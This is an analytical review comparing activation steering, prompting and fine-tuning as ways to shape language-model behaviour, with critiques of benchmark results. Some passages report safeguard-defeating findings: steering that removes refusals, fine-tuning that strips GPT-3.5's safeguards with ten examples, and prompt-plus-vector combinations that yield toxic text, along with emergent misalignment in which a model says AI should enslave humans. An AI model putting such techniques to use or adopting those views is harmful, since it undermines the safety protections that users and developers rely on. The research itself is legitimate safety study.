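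Examples take time to prepare, so Yang and colleagues tested how well each method works with few of them. They repeated the training with 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept and compared the gains with those from the full 144. On the 9B model, difference in means and HyperSteer kept a fairly large part of their full effect with a few examples. LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the prompt-copying edit needed more examples to come close to their full effect.

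Keeping a large part of a small effect is not much of an advantage, however. In a separate test, the team gave every method 24 examples per concept and averaged the gain over five different selections of examples:

| Method, with 24 examples | Gain on 2B | Gain on 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept (no examples) | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| Prompt-copying edit, every layer | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.59 |
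| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Single vector, RePS | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The prompt-copying edit needs more than 24 examples to perform at its best, but with 24 it already performs far better than a difference in means. At the earlier estimate of five minutes per example, checking 24 examples takes two hours instead of twelve. HyperSteer's figures make it look better than it is, because its hypernetwork has already learned from many other concepts.

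LoRA's result on the 9B model is far below its gain of 0.69 in the language test. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different instructions, but it suggests that LoRA may not work for an operator with only a couple of dozen examples.

Results also depend on which examples are chosen. On the 2B model, results from a difference in means had a standard deviation of 0.04 across selections of examples, more than the method's average gain of 0.03. Full fine-tuning varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A prompt without examples does not have this source of variation.

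### Why a vector works on some inputs and backfires on others

A steering vector that works on average can still do the opposite of what the operator wants on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this closely, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattery and willingness to accept correction, using Llama 2 7B Chat and the 14B version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

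For each question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded how strongly the model preferred the wanted answer to the other one, and fitted a straight line to the results. A steep upward slope means the vector works well on that question, and a downward slope means it pushes the model away from the wanted answer. In many of the sets, almost half of the questions had a downward slope. For some behaviours, the typical slope was close to zero, so the vector had little effect either way.

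Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether an answer was labelled A or B, or Yes or No. The team had balanced these labels in the training data so that the vector wouldn't simply encode a preference for one of them, but the vectors still worked better when the wanted answer had a particular label. That label differed from one behaviour to another.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well without these instructions mostly still worked with them, but less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem for alignment, because operators usually steer a model when its current behaviour is wrong.

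Later work traces the failures to the geometry of the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun took the difference in activations for each pair of examples and measured how closely these differences pointed in the same direction as their average, the steering vector. For behaviours whose differences aligned closely with the vector, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions.

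For example, in two dimensions, if half of the differences point north-east and half south-east, their average points due east, 45 degrees away from every one of them. If the differences scatter in all directions, the average is short and describes none of them. Admitting uncertainty about an obscure date and about a medical symptom might involve different directions, in which case a vector computed from both would not suit either.

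The second predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the vector:

d′ = distance between the two group averages ÷ typical spread within a group

Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer. However, a direction can separate the groups without steering the model, as the linear probe in AxBench showed. Braun compared difference-in-means vectors with each other, and both measures predict which behaviours such a vector will suit.

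More data would probably not help the difficult behaviours. For most of them, a vector from 150 pairs already had a similarity above 0.95 to one from 500 pairs (1 would mean the same direction), and Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used 250. The average had stabilised, but the individual differences that went into it still pointed in different directions. Changing how the examples are written doesn't solve the problem either. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing them, with or without an instruction, worked examples and the final answer. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, but none was clearly best. All seven ways had a positive effect on average but often backfired on individual questions.

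An operator can calculate both predictors before steering, from the activations recorded for the vector, so they are a useful early warning. But the evidence for them comes from multiple-choice questions and one model, released in 2023. They also apply only to fixed vectors, not to edits that vary with the input.

### One strength for all conditions

Developers usually choose a steering strength on clean test questions, but in use the same strength has to work inside whatever instructions and formatting surround the user's request. To imitate these conditions in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one strength for each method and kept it for every test. They tested four kinds of vector on models with 2 to 13 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusal and hallucination.

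Some methods failed even under the original conditions. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the average probability of the desired answer to the hallucination questions was 0.59 without steering. Steering with a difference-in-means vector raised it to 0.78, but steering with a vector along the main direction of variation in the activations lowered it to 0.36.

The team then gave the model a role to play, reworded the template around the question, or encoded the text in Base64, a string of letters and digits. The effects of roles and templates ranged from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.13. Base64 brought the probability to between 0.46 and 0.51 for both main methods, on all four models and both behaviours in the main comparison.

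The Base64 score of 0.5 is what a model gets by guessing between two answers, so the models may not have understood the encoded questions. That is a simpler explanation than brittleness in the steering, which is how Ding and colleagues read the result, and the comparison doesn't include unsteered or prompted models on the same text. The results for roles and templates are better evidence, though much less dramatic.

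The benchmark also grades each method pass or fail on control, preserved ability and robustness. To pass on control, a method has to reach a set level, improve on the unsteered model and be stable. None of the eight combinations of method and model did this on the refusal questions, including a vector that raised the wanted answer from 0.65 to 0.77. Four combinations passed on ability, all with difference-in-means vectors, and one of those also passed on robustness. The failures are unsurprising given the strict thresholds, and we can't tell whether prompting or fine-tuning would have passed because the test included neither.

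### Steering and prompting in summaries

Having a model choose between two answers is a poor test of how it writes. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested difference-in-means vectors on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts and tried to change the summaries' main topic, sentiment, reading level and toxicity.

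Steering changed the first three in all the models. On news articles, with sentiment scored from −1 to 1, Llama's 1B model scored −0.08 with an ordinary prompt, 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism, and 0.20 and 0.79 with steering vectors of strength 1 and 2. In larger models, however, prompting was about as strong as steering. The paper's abstract describes prompting as the weaker method without this qualification.

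Steering strengths above 2 damaged the text in two stages. First the model invented facts that fitted the steering direction, such as cheerful events not in the article. Then it repeated a few words associated with the target until the summary was useless. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with reading level, which makes sense because a summary can become simpler without changing what it reports. Larger models withstood higher strengths. Prompting had almost no effect on quality.

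Combining a prompt with a vector of moderate strength gave the best balance. On Gemma's 12B model, a vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move the sentiment score to 0.5 in either direction. With a suitable prompt, a strength of 0.5 was enough, well below the level where the text breaks down. The advantage of adding a prompt shrank as the strength rose. Heyman and Vandeputte had a similar result with formatting instructions, so there is now evidence from two quite different tasks for using the methods together.

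In the toxicity experiments, a vector alone hardly made the models toxic until it had also ruined their writing, probably because safety training counteracted it. But on Llama's 3B model, a prompt and a moderate vector together produced toxic summaries that were still readable. Safety tests that try prompts and edits separately could miss this.

### Effects on safety

The summaries showed few side effects, but the team looked for them only in style and content. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked at the model's wider conduct. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion weights to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, then measured the effect on nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets. To summarise the unintended changes, they squared each one, averaged the squares and took the square root, so an improvement in one area can't offset a loss in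 another, as it can in SteerScope's composite.

Removing refusals worked best. The two most effective methods closed more than half the gap between the model's usual behaviour and complete compliance on every model but the smallest. Reducing hallucination worked on only some models, and reducing bias never closed more than a fifth of the gap.

Reasoning performance changed by less than 2%, probably partly because the team had discarded any setting that noticeably altered the model's predictions on ordinary requests. Social behaviour suffered much more, with measures such as flattery, favouring particular brands and prolonging conversations getting worse by up to 76%. Removing refusals reduced accuracy on simple moral questions by up to 26%.

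Some side effects had no obvious connection with the target. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to stay faithful to a supplied text also made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, which a check for hallucinations alone would have missed.

Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, which applies the vector only when the activations for the user's request resemble those of requests that call for it. For refusal, this kept the effect of unrestricted steering but caused far fewer side effects. It worked less well for bias, because requests that might elicit bias look much like ordinary ones, so the edit switched on too often. The railway behaviour has the same difficulty, since questions the model can and can't answer may be worded almost identically.

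These results are a reason to test every edit widely before use, but they don't show that edits are worse than prompting or fine-tuning. Siu and colleagues didn't run the same tests on a prompt or a fine-tuned model, and two of their three targets are hard for any method.

### Prompts that depend on their wording

Prompts also have reliability problems. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts with worked examples, such as the spacing and separators, and found that accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points on Llama 2 13B. Lu and colleagues had shown earlier, with models of the GPT-3 generation, that reordering the same examples could change results from excellent to no better than guessing.

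Some of this sensitivity may come from the way researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the variation came from rigid scoring, such as software that accepted an answer only in an exact form. When a language model judged whether the answers were right, the variation fell substantially. Large swings in older studies are therefore weak evidence about current models. But the variation is still a problem for operators whose software needs answers in an exact form.

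SteerScope provides a more direct measurement for instilling a behaviour, because it includes two prompts for the same concepts. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one of them separately for each concept. The other is a fixed sentence that tells the model to include the concept even if the answer then makes no sense. On the English instructions of the language test, they compare as follows:

| | 2B: written for the concept | 2B: fixed sentence | 9B: written for the concept | 9B: fixed sentence |
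|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept mark | 0.96 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 1.45 |
| Loss of relevance | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Gain in combined score | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.03 | 0.98 |

The fixed sentence is worse in every respect on the 2B model. The 9B model follows it much more literally and produces more of the concept than under any other method in the test, but its output is much less relevant. The two prompts behave very differently on the 9B model, which the combined scores don't show because they are nearly the same. Wording can therefore control strength roughly but not predictably, since the same change lowered the concept mark on the 2B model and raised it on the 9B model.

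Prompts are also easier than vectors for a hostile user to override, as the RePS experiments on suppressing a concept showed.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning leaves no instruction for a user to attack, but it can change much more than the developer intended. In SteerScope's language test, for example, full fine-tuning reduced the relevance of English answers by 0.68 on the 2B model and 0.53 on the 9B model, compared with 0.30 and 0.19 for LoRA. The team fine-tuned only on answers that contain the concept, so the models had no examples of when to leave it out. The difference between the two methods is uncertain because full fine-tuning covered few concepts, but it agrees with *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), which found that LoRA preserved a model's earlier abilities better than full fine-tuning but usually learned the new material less well.

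The effects on safety are more worrying. Siu and colleagues cite 2024 studies in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models more toxic, less fair and less safe overall. In one of these, Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions weakened safety, though less. Training a model to admit uncertainty could therefore make it more willing to answer dangerous questions, even if the training data contains no dangerous examples.

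Narrow training can even change a model's apparent character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without saying so. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect didn't appear when the examples had the same code but the users asked for it for a computer security class, so what the model learned depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

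The selected questions were likely to reveal the problem, and the rate was lower on broader sets. Insecure code is also very different from the data a developer would use to teach politeness. But even a small correction can cause the problem. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from bad medical advice and other narrow data, in models as small as 0.5 billion weights, and a single rank-1 LoRA correction was enough to produce it. Such a correction is little more than a steering vector with a variable strength.

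## Experiments on truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness

Most of AxBench's concepts are narrow, whereas aligning a language model usually means the broader task of getting it to tell the truth, help the user and refuse to cause harm. Developers normally start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, fine-tune it on sample answers so that it follows instructions, and then apply preference training such as RLHF or DPO. A prompt or an activation edit that could replace this training would save far more than one that can only adjust an already trained model.

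Wehner and colleagues counted 56 papers that report success in using activation edits to steer broad behaviours such as honesty and harmlessness, and 8 that report failure. Researchers are less likely to publish failures, though, and a success may be only a small improvement on the unsteered model.

### Shifting attention heads towards true answers

Li, Patel and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) in 2023, and later teams still use it as a baseline. The developer runs questions with true and false answers through the model and records the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, the developer then trains a linear probe to tell the true answers from the false ones. Meta's LLaMA 7B has 1,024 heads, and ITI edits only the 48 or so with the most accurate probes. During generation, the software shifts the output x of each chosen head:

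x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction from false to true, usually a difference in means, σ is the typical spread of the head's outputs along that direction, and α is the steering strength. The shift is the same for every token, so ITI adds as little computation at inference as any other fixed vector.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, ITI raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score includes informativeness because a model that answered every question with "I have no comment" would never say anything false. Li and colleagues found that increasing the intervention's strength made answers more truthful but less helpful, the same trade-off as in the railway example.

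Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) needed only a few hundred labelled examples, but they came from TruthfulQA itself, so the test questions closely resembled the training data. On the untuned LLaMA 7B, worked examples in the prompt raised the TruthfulQA score more than ITI did. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) notes that every new concept needs its own labelled data and probes.

### Pairs that the model writes itself

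In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) had the base model write the examples. Their method, AlignEZ, asks the model what a helpful assistant's answer to a question should be like, and what a harmful one's should be like. The model then answers the question under each description. AlignEZ discards pairs that are too similar and extracts the main directions in which the remaining pairs' activation differences vary, whereas ITI would average the differences.

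At run time, the software picks the directions that suit the user's question and applies them one after another in five layers. For each direction θ, it computes

x ← x + g(x·θ)θ

To add helpfulness, g keeps the size of the shift between −1 and 1. To reduce harmfulness, g removes the part of the activation that points along a harmful direction. The shift depends on the activation, and nobody has to search for a steering strength.

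For the 144 questions in the earlier compute estimate, generating four 200-token examples per question would take about 1,800 trillion operations in Llama 3.1 8B, less than half as many as the LoRA run. The larger saving is in labour, since nobody has to write or check an answer.

Adila and colleagues tested four base models on maths and coding, commonsense reasoning, writing, and requests for harmful content. GPT-4 compared each answer with the unedited model's. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks. The middle column shows results for the difference-in-means method of Rimsky and colleagues.

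| Base model | ITI | Difference in means | AlignEZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.1 | −5.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.9 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6 | 15.4 | 9.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 4.8 | 14.6 | 7.4 |

AlignEZ improved the model in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, compared with 12 for ITI and 9 for the difference in means, so it was the most dependable of the three. The paper's claim that it consistently outperforms the others is too strong, because the difference in means averaged 7.4 overall, compared with 7.2 for AlignEZ, and did much better on the two larger models.

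The comparison's setup also gives AlignEZ an advantage. The team computed the other two methods' vectors from one set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness and used them for every task, including maths. AlignEZ's prompts, by contrast, name the task, asking for a "creative" assistant for writing and an accurate one for maths.

The self-written pairs are noisy. A separate reward model gave the supposedly helpful answer the higher score in 46% to 74% of pairs, depending on the model and task, where chance would give 50%. Generating more pairs made them worse and more alike.

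Adila and colleagues' own examples of improvement suggest that the AlignEZ edit affects presentation more than correctness. In one, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B gives a total of $250 and the edited model gives $380, but the correct total is $280. On a test that checks individual facts in longer answers, the same model's score fell slightly with AlignEZ, from 0.444 to 0.436. AlignEZ may make a base model behave more like an assistant, but these results provide no evidence that it makes the model more truthful.

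### Optimising the activation at every token

*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RE-Control, which calculates a new edit for every token, whereas ITI and AlignEZ fix their directions in advance. RE-Control uses a value function, a small network that predicts from the current activation how good the finished answer will be.

The value function trains on the language model's answers to the 161,000 training prompts in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model scores each finished answer. The value function learns to predict this score at the last token. At every earlier token, it learns to match its own prediction for the next token, so information about the score gradually spreads back through the answer.

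When the model generates text, the software starts with an edit u of zero and improves it in small steps:

u ← u + step size × (gradient of the value function at h + u)

The gradient is the direction in which the predicted grade rises fastest. Kong and colleagues took 30 steps in this direction per token for Vicuna 7B and 200 for Falcon 7B. Too many steps, or steps that were too large, made the text incoherent, so they chose the number and size of the steps using a separate set of prompts.

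GPT-4 compared the answers to 300 test prompts with the answers people preferred in the dataset. The table gives the win rate and the hours taken by a full test run. Controlled decoding is an alternative that scores several candidate tokens at each position and favours the highest-scoring ones.

| Method | Vicuna: wins | Vicuna: hours | Falcon: wins | Falcon: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 57.6 | 0.60 | 42.3 | 0.67 |
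| Prompt | 66.0 | 0.69 | 52.3 | 0.59 |
| Fixed vector | 64.3 | 0.65 | 52.6 | 0.56 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 | 0.85 | 58.0 | 1.93 |
| RE-Control with prompt | 80.3 | 0.93 | 62.6 | 2.00 |
| Controlled decoding | 74.6 | 32.13 | 49.6 | 48.13 |

RE-Control has the highest win rate of any single method on both models, and adding a prompt raises it further. With 300 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of five or six points, so RE-Control's lead over prompting alone is reasonably clear on Vicuna but not on Falcon. On Falcon, prompting alone had a much higher average reward-model score than RE-Control (4.01 against 3.51).

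Both of the simpler baselines are weak. The prompt contains an instruction to give "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" but nothing about avoiding harm, which is half of what the test measures. It is also Vicuna's standard system prompt, so the "unsteered" Vicuna ran without the instructions its developers intended.

The fixed vector has a more basic disadvantage because Kong and colleagues applied all their edits at the last layer, immediately before the model converts its activations into token probabilities. A fixed vector added there changes each token's score by the same amount at every position, whatever the text is about. The earlier experiments added vectors in the middle layers, where they can influence the computation that follows.

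RE-Control's edit also acts at the last layer, so it directly changes only the choice of the next token and affects later tokens only through the tokens already chosen. Kong and colleagues suggest that the method works better than controlled decoding because it edits activations and not just token probabilities, but editing last-layer activations is hard to distinguish from editing token probabilities.

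### The running cost of repeated steps

RE-Control's total test time was 1.3 times that of the fixed vector on Vicuna and 3.4 times on Falcon. Kong and colleagues don't state how many prompts they timed, but if the runs covered all 8,550 test prompts, RE-Control averaged 0.36 seconds per answer on Vicuna and 0.81 on Falcon, compared with 0.27 and 0.24 for the fixed vector. The timings are rough, since the Falcon runs with a prompt or a vector were faster than the run with neither, perhaps because the answers were shorter.

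These ratios understate the difference in added time because most of the total time goes into running the model itself. On Vicuna, the fixed vector added 0.05 hours to the unsteered run, and RE-Control added 0.25 hours.

The number of operations shows the difference more clearly. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, developed RE-Control further and took 100 steps per token. One of their models, Hermes 3 8B, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the earlier cost figures apply to it. The value function has three layers and about 34 million weights. Each step runs forward through them and back to the activation, at 4 operations per weight:

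100 × 4 × 34 million ≈ 13 billion operations per token

The steps add more than 80% to the 16 billion operations the model already performs. They take over 60 times as many operations as attending to a cached 400-token prompt, and about three million times as many as adding a fixed vector, which takes 4,096 additions. Over about 1,700 answers of 200 tokens each, the steps use as much computing as the whole LoRA training run in the cost example.

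RE-Control's steps have to run one after another, because each starts from the result of the last. An answer of 256 tokens, the longest that Ashrafi and colleagues allowed, needs 25,600 steps. They describe such edits as lightweight but report no timings. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes another method that improves its output iteratively at run time, so RE-Control isn't the only method that needs extra computation at that stage.

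Setting up RE-Control also takes compute. If every training answer has 128 tokens, generating the answers and training the value function for 100 passes takes around 700,000 trillion operations, 150 times as many as the LoRA run in the cost example. DPO on the same dataset would probably need more, because it passes both answers in every pair through the full model. But DPO training is done once and the correction can then be merged into the model, while RE-Control needs extra compute every time the model runs.

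### Weak fine-tuned baselines

Kong and colleagues also compared RE-Control with DPO and with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They used LoRA at rank 8 for both DPO and PPO. On Vicuna, RE-Control had a higher GPT-4 win rate than either, and its average reward-model score was 6.21, compared with 6.05 for DPO and 6.09 for PPO. They called RE-Control a competitive alternative to fine-tuning.

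The grades are poor evidence for this because the value function learned to predict grades from the same reward model that scored the test outputs. The DPO model may also have been undertrained. Its learning rate was one millionth, which is low for LoRA, and the paper lists only one configuration for it, whereas RE-Control's step size and number of steps were tuned.

Ashrafi and colleagues ran DPO at five times that learning rate, with the same rank and the same number of training steps. They also changed the value function's training. Their version, Pref-CTRL, still learns to predict grades, but an additional term widens the gap between its scores for the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair. Another keeps its scores for the model's own answers close to those for the preferred ones. They tested it on HH-RLHF and on SHP, a dataset of comments that Reddit users ranked. These are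 the percentages of wins against the human-preferred answers, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.1:

| Dataset and model | DPO | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna 7B | 56.3 | 53.5 | 53.7 |
| SHP, Hermes 3 8B | 65.8 | 60.9 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna 7B | 81.2 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes 3 8B | 75.8 | 73.1 | 73.6 |

DPO now comes first in every row, including the row with Kong and colleagues' model and dataset. The learning rate may not fully explain this, because Ashrafi and colleagues also used a different reward model, longer answers and a different judge. Two other judges mostly agreed with GPT-5.1, and DPO beat Pref-CTRL in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Pref-CTRL therefore comes close to DPO but doesn't match it, as the paper's conclusion claims, even though the DPO run used default settings.

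The gain over RE-Control is also very small. On SHP with Vicuna, it is 0.2 points, or two answers in a thousand. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant, which is hard to believe.

In a secondary comparison on HH-RLHF with Hermes 3, Ashrafi and colleagues also tested conditional steering with a fixed vector. With GPT-5.1 as judge, it won 74.7% of comparisons, against 73.6% for Pref-CTRL. Its win rate was also slightly higher under a second judge, but 4.4 points lower under the third. The hundred steps per token may therefore add little over a well-placed fixed vector. The main results include neither an unsteered model nor a prompted one, so they don't show how much either value-function method contributed.

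AlignEZ's comparisons with preference training have similar weaknesses. Adila and colleagues report that a Mistral 7B base model trained with DPO on 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset, with AlignEZ added, matched one trained with DPO on 25%. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so one pass through 1% of it in batches of 16 updates the weights fewer than 40 times. The result shows that AlignEZ helps a model that has had very little preference training, but not that it could replace a full training run.

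In another test, they edited the base Llama 3.2 3B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at once. Automatic reward models scored it higher than Meta's preference-trained version, which was given a prompt asking for the same qualities. This is the most direct evidence that an edit can replace preference training. But the prompt they list uses a plain "Human" and "Assistant" layout instead of the format Meta trained the model on, which may have lowered the scores of Meta's version. Meta's training was also not aimed at humour.

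### Aligning a base model with three examples

A base model often responds to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that a good prompt is enough to turn such a model into an assistant. To measure how much alignment training changes a model, they first took answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

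The base and aligned models differed mostly on tokens related to style or safety, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". They differed most near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment training mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while its knowledge comes from the base model.

The percentages overstate how similar the models are, because at each position the base model is continuing text that the chat model wrote. A few tokens can also decide the whole answer, such as the opening "Sorry" in the Prefix Steering experiments, and the base model might never have chosen them itself. Harmlessness training is mostly meant to produce those few tokens.

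Lin and colleagues' prompt, URIAL, uses the same general instructions and three worked examples for every request. The sample answers acknowledge the question, list details and end with a summary that includes safety warnings. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long. With caching, it would add 3.3% to the computation per token in Llama 3.1 8B, far less than RE-Control's steps would add, and take up 133 MB of memory.

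On a test of 1,000 instructions, the Mistral 7B base model with URIAL scored 4.63 out of 5, while Mistral's instruction-tuned version scored 4.44. However, Mistral had released that version as a quick demonstration, with no preference training. The result for Llama 2 70B is more impressive, because the base model with URIAL did better than Meta's chat version, which had gone through RLHF.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on base models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. It used MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations that had supplied only 8% of the original URIAL test. Base models prompted with URIAL did worse than their official instruction-tuned versions, especially when the base model was more capable. The gap was significant on the second question in each conversation, possibly because URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. Adding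 many more examples did not reliably help.

Longer examples could perhaps fix the weakness in the second turn, but they would cost more to run. The gap also widens with more capable models, which is a bigger problem for the idea that prompts can replace fine-tuning. The official versions were trained on far more than three examples, so the test compares two finished products, not two uses of the same data. That is still the relevant comparison for an operator choosing between them.

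### Which models had already been aligned

RE-Control and Pref-CTRL provide little evidence on whether activation edits can replace the whole alignment process, because they started from models that were already assistants. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it had learned from the answers of a model with preference training. Hermes 3 had also been extensively fine-tuned. It is less clear whether the Falcon model was already an assistant, since Kong and colleagues name the instruction-tuned version but link to the untuned one.

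AlignEZ and URIAL started from base models, but the pretraining data of a base model from 2024 probably includes a good deal of chatbot output from the web. When AlignEZ makes Llama 3.1 8B decline to write that global warming is a hoax, the model may be drawing on refusals in that data. This would make it easier to elicit assistant behavior from a recent base model than from an older one, although the MT-Bench results suggest that fine-tuning benefits even more from better base models.

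None of the helpfulness or harmlessness tests covered here was run on a model from 2025 or 2026. Pref-CTRL was published in 2026, but it was tested on models from 2023 and 2024, and only the judge is newer. AlignEZ was tested on two small versions of one 2025 model, DeepSeek-R1, but only on maths, where it raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points.

Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At 100 steps per token, 10,000 tokens would need a million steps. Ashrafi and colleagues tested only single exchanges and warn that longer texts and conversations may require changes to the method. These teams also did not run the broad safety checks that revealed side effects in SteeringSafety, so a method could raise the win rate for harmlessness and still cause undetected damage elsewhere.

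## Studies of scale: adding and combining many behaviours

Most experiments give a model one behaviour at a time. An operator who wants a model to have hundreds also needs to know how many resources adding another will take, and whether the model can show several in the same answer. A method may need very few resources to add behaviours and still fail to combine them.

### One training run for thousands of behaviours

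With ordinary LoRA or trained vectors, the thousandth behaviour needs as many examples and as much training as the first. A hypernetwork replaces the separate runs with a shared one. The developer trains it on a large collection of behaviours, each with a description and sample answers, until it can turn a description into a vector or LoRA correction that produces such answers. For a new behaviour, the developer only writes a description and runs the hypernetwork. The setup cost becomes

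setup cost per behaviour = (shared training ÷ number of behaviours) + one run of the hypernetwork

This helps only if the hypernetwork works on descriptions that weren't in its training set.

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained a hypernetwork to produce steering vectors for the Gemma 2 models. They used about 16,000 concept descriptions from AxBench, with 72 instructions and sample answers for each, and tested it on 500 other concepts. The hypernetwork is a copy of the Gemma model it steers, minus the last few layers. In the strongest version, extra attention blocks also give it access to the model's activations on the user's request. It outputs one vector, which the software adds at layer 20. The scores use AxBench's scale from 0 to 2:

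| Method | 2B: training concepts | 2B: new concepts | 9B: training concepts | 9B: new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1, trained separately on each concept | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and request | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

HyperSteer performs on par with prompting, as Sun and colleagues claim, but only on concepts in its training set. It does clearly worse than prompting on new concepts, which are the reason to build a hypernetwork, though it still scores higher on them than ReFT-r1 does on its own training concepts. Performance on new concepts rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training concepts was multiplied by the same factor, so further gains would need far more data.

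The strongest version of HyperSteer also needs computation that an ordinary vector doesn't, because its vector depends on the user's request and the hypernetwork has to run again for each one. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, measured the delay on one GPU. The 2B model took 35 milliseconds to process a prompt without HyperSteer and 124 milliseconds with it, although generation afterwards was no slower. An operator could store and reuse the vectors from the description-only version, but those scored much lower.

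Sun and colleagues calculated that training one ReFT-r1 vector for the 2B model takes about 666 trillion operations. They then measured how much training HyperSteer needed to reach the same loss on ten of its training concepts. The computing per concept, in trillions of operations, followed this curve:

88 + 1,521 × e^(−0.0034 × number of concepts)

According to the curve, HyperSteer starts to take less computing per concept than separate training at about 285 concepts, and its computing per concept levels off after one or two thousand. At 16,000 concepts, the total is about 1.4 million trillion operations, as much as training 2,100 separate ReFT-r1 vectors. An operator with 300 behaviours would save hardly any computing, and a hypernetwork trained on so few would probably do badly on new ones. The sample answers are a smaller expense, since all 1.15 million would cost under $70 at the price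 Wu and colleagues paid for GPT-4o mini in AxBench.

### A small network that runs at every token

Jin and colleagues' own method, flow-based activation steering (FLAS), also takes a description of the concept, but it moves the activation in several small steps instead of adding one vector:

h ← h + (T ÷ N) × v(h, t, c)

Here c is the description, N is the number of steps, t is how far the process has got, and T sets the overall strength. The network v is a single transformer block. Its output depends on the current activation, so each token gets its own edit, and later steps can change direction. On the 2B model, v has 98 million trained weights, compared with 2.6 billion in HyperSteer.

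Jin and colleagues held out 500 of AxBench's 16,000 concepts, trained FLAS on the rest, and tested it on 100 of the held-out concepts. With three steps and the same strength for every concept, it scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model. With one step, the 2B score fell to 0.837. Versions trained on fewer concepts did worse, and FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to beat the prompting score.

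Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned method to outperform prompting consistently on AxBench. The evidence is good for the 2B model, where prompting scored 0.762, but on the 9B model the lead is only 0.022. They took the prompting scores from the HyperSteer paper, which used a different set of new concepts. They also estimate that choosing another 100 concepts could shift FLAS's 2B score by 0.038 in either direction, so the 9B result is best read as a tie.

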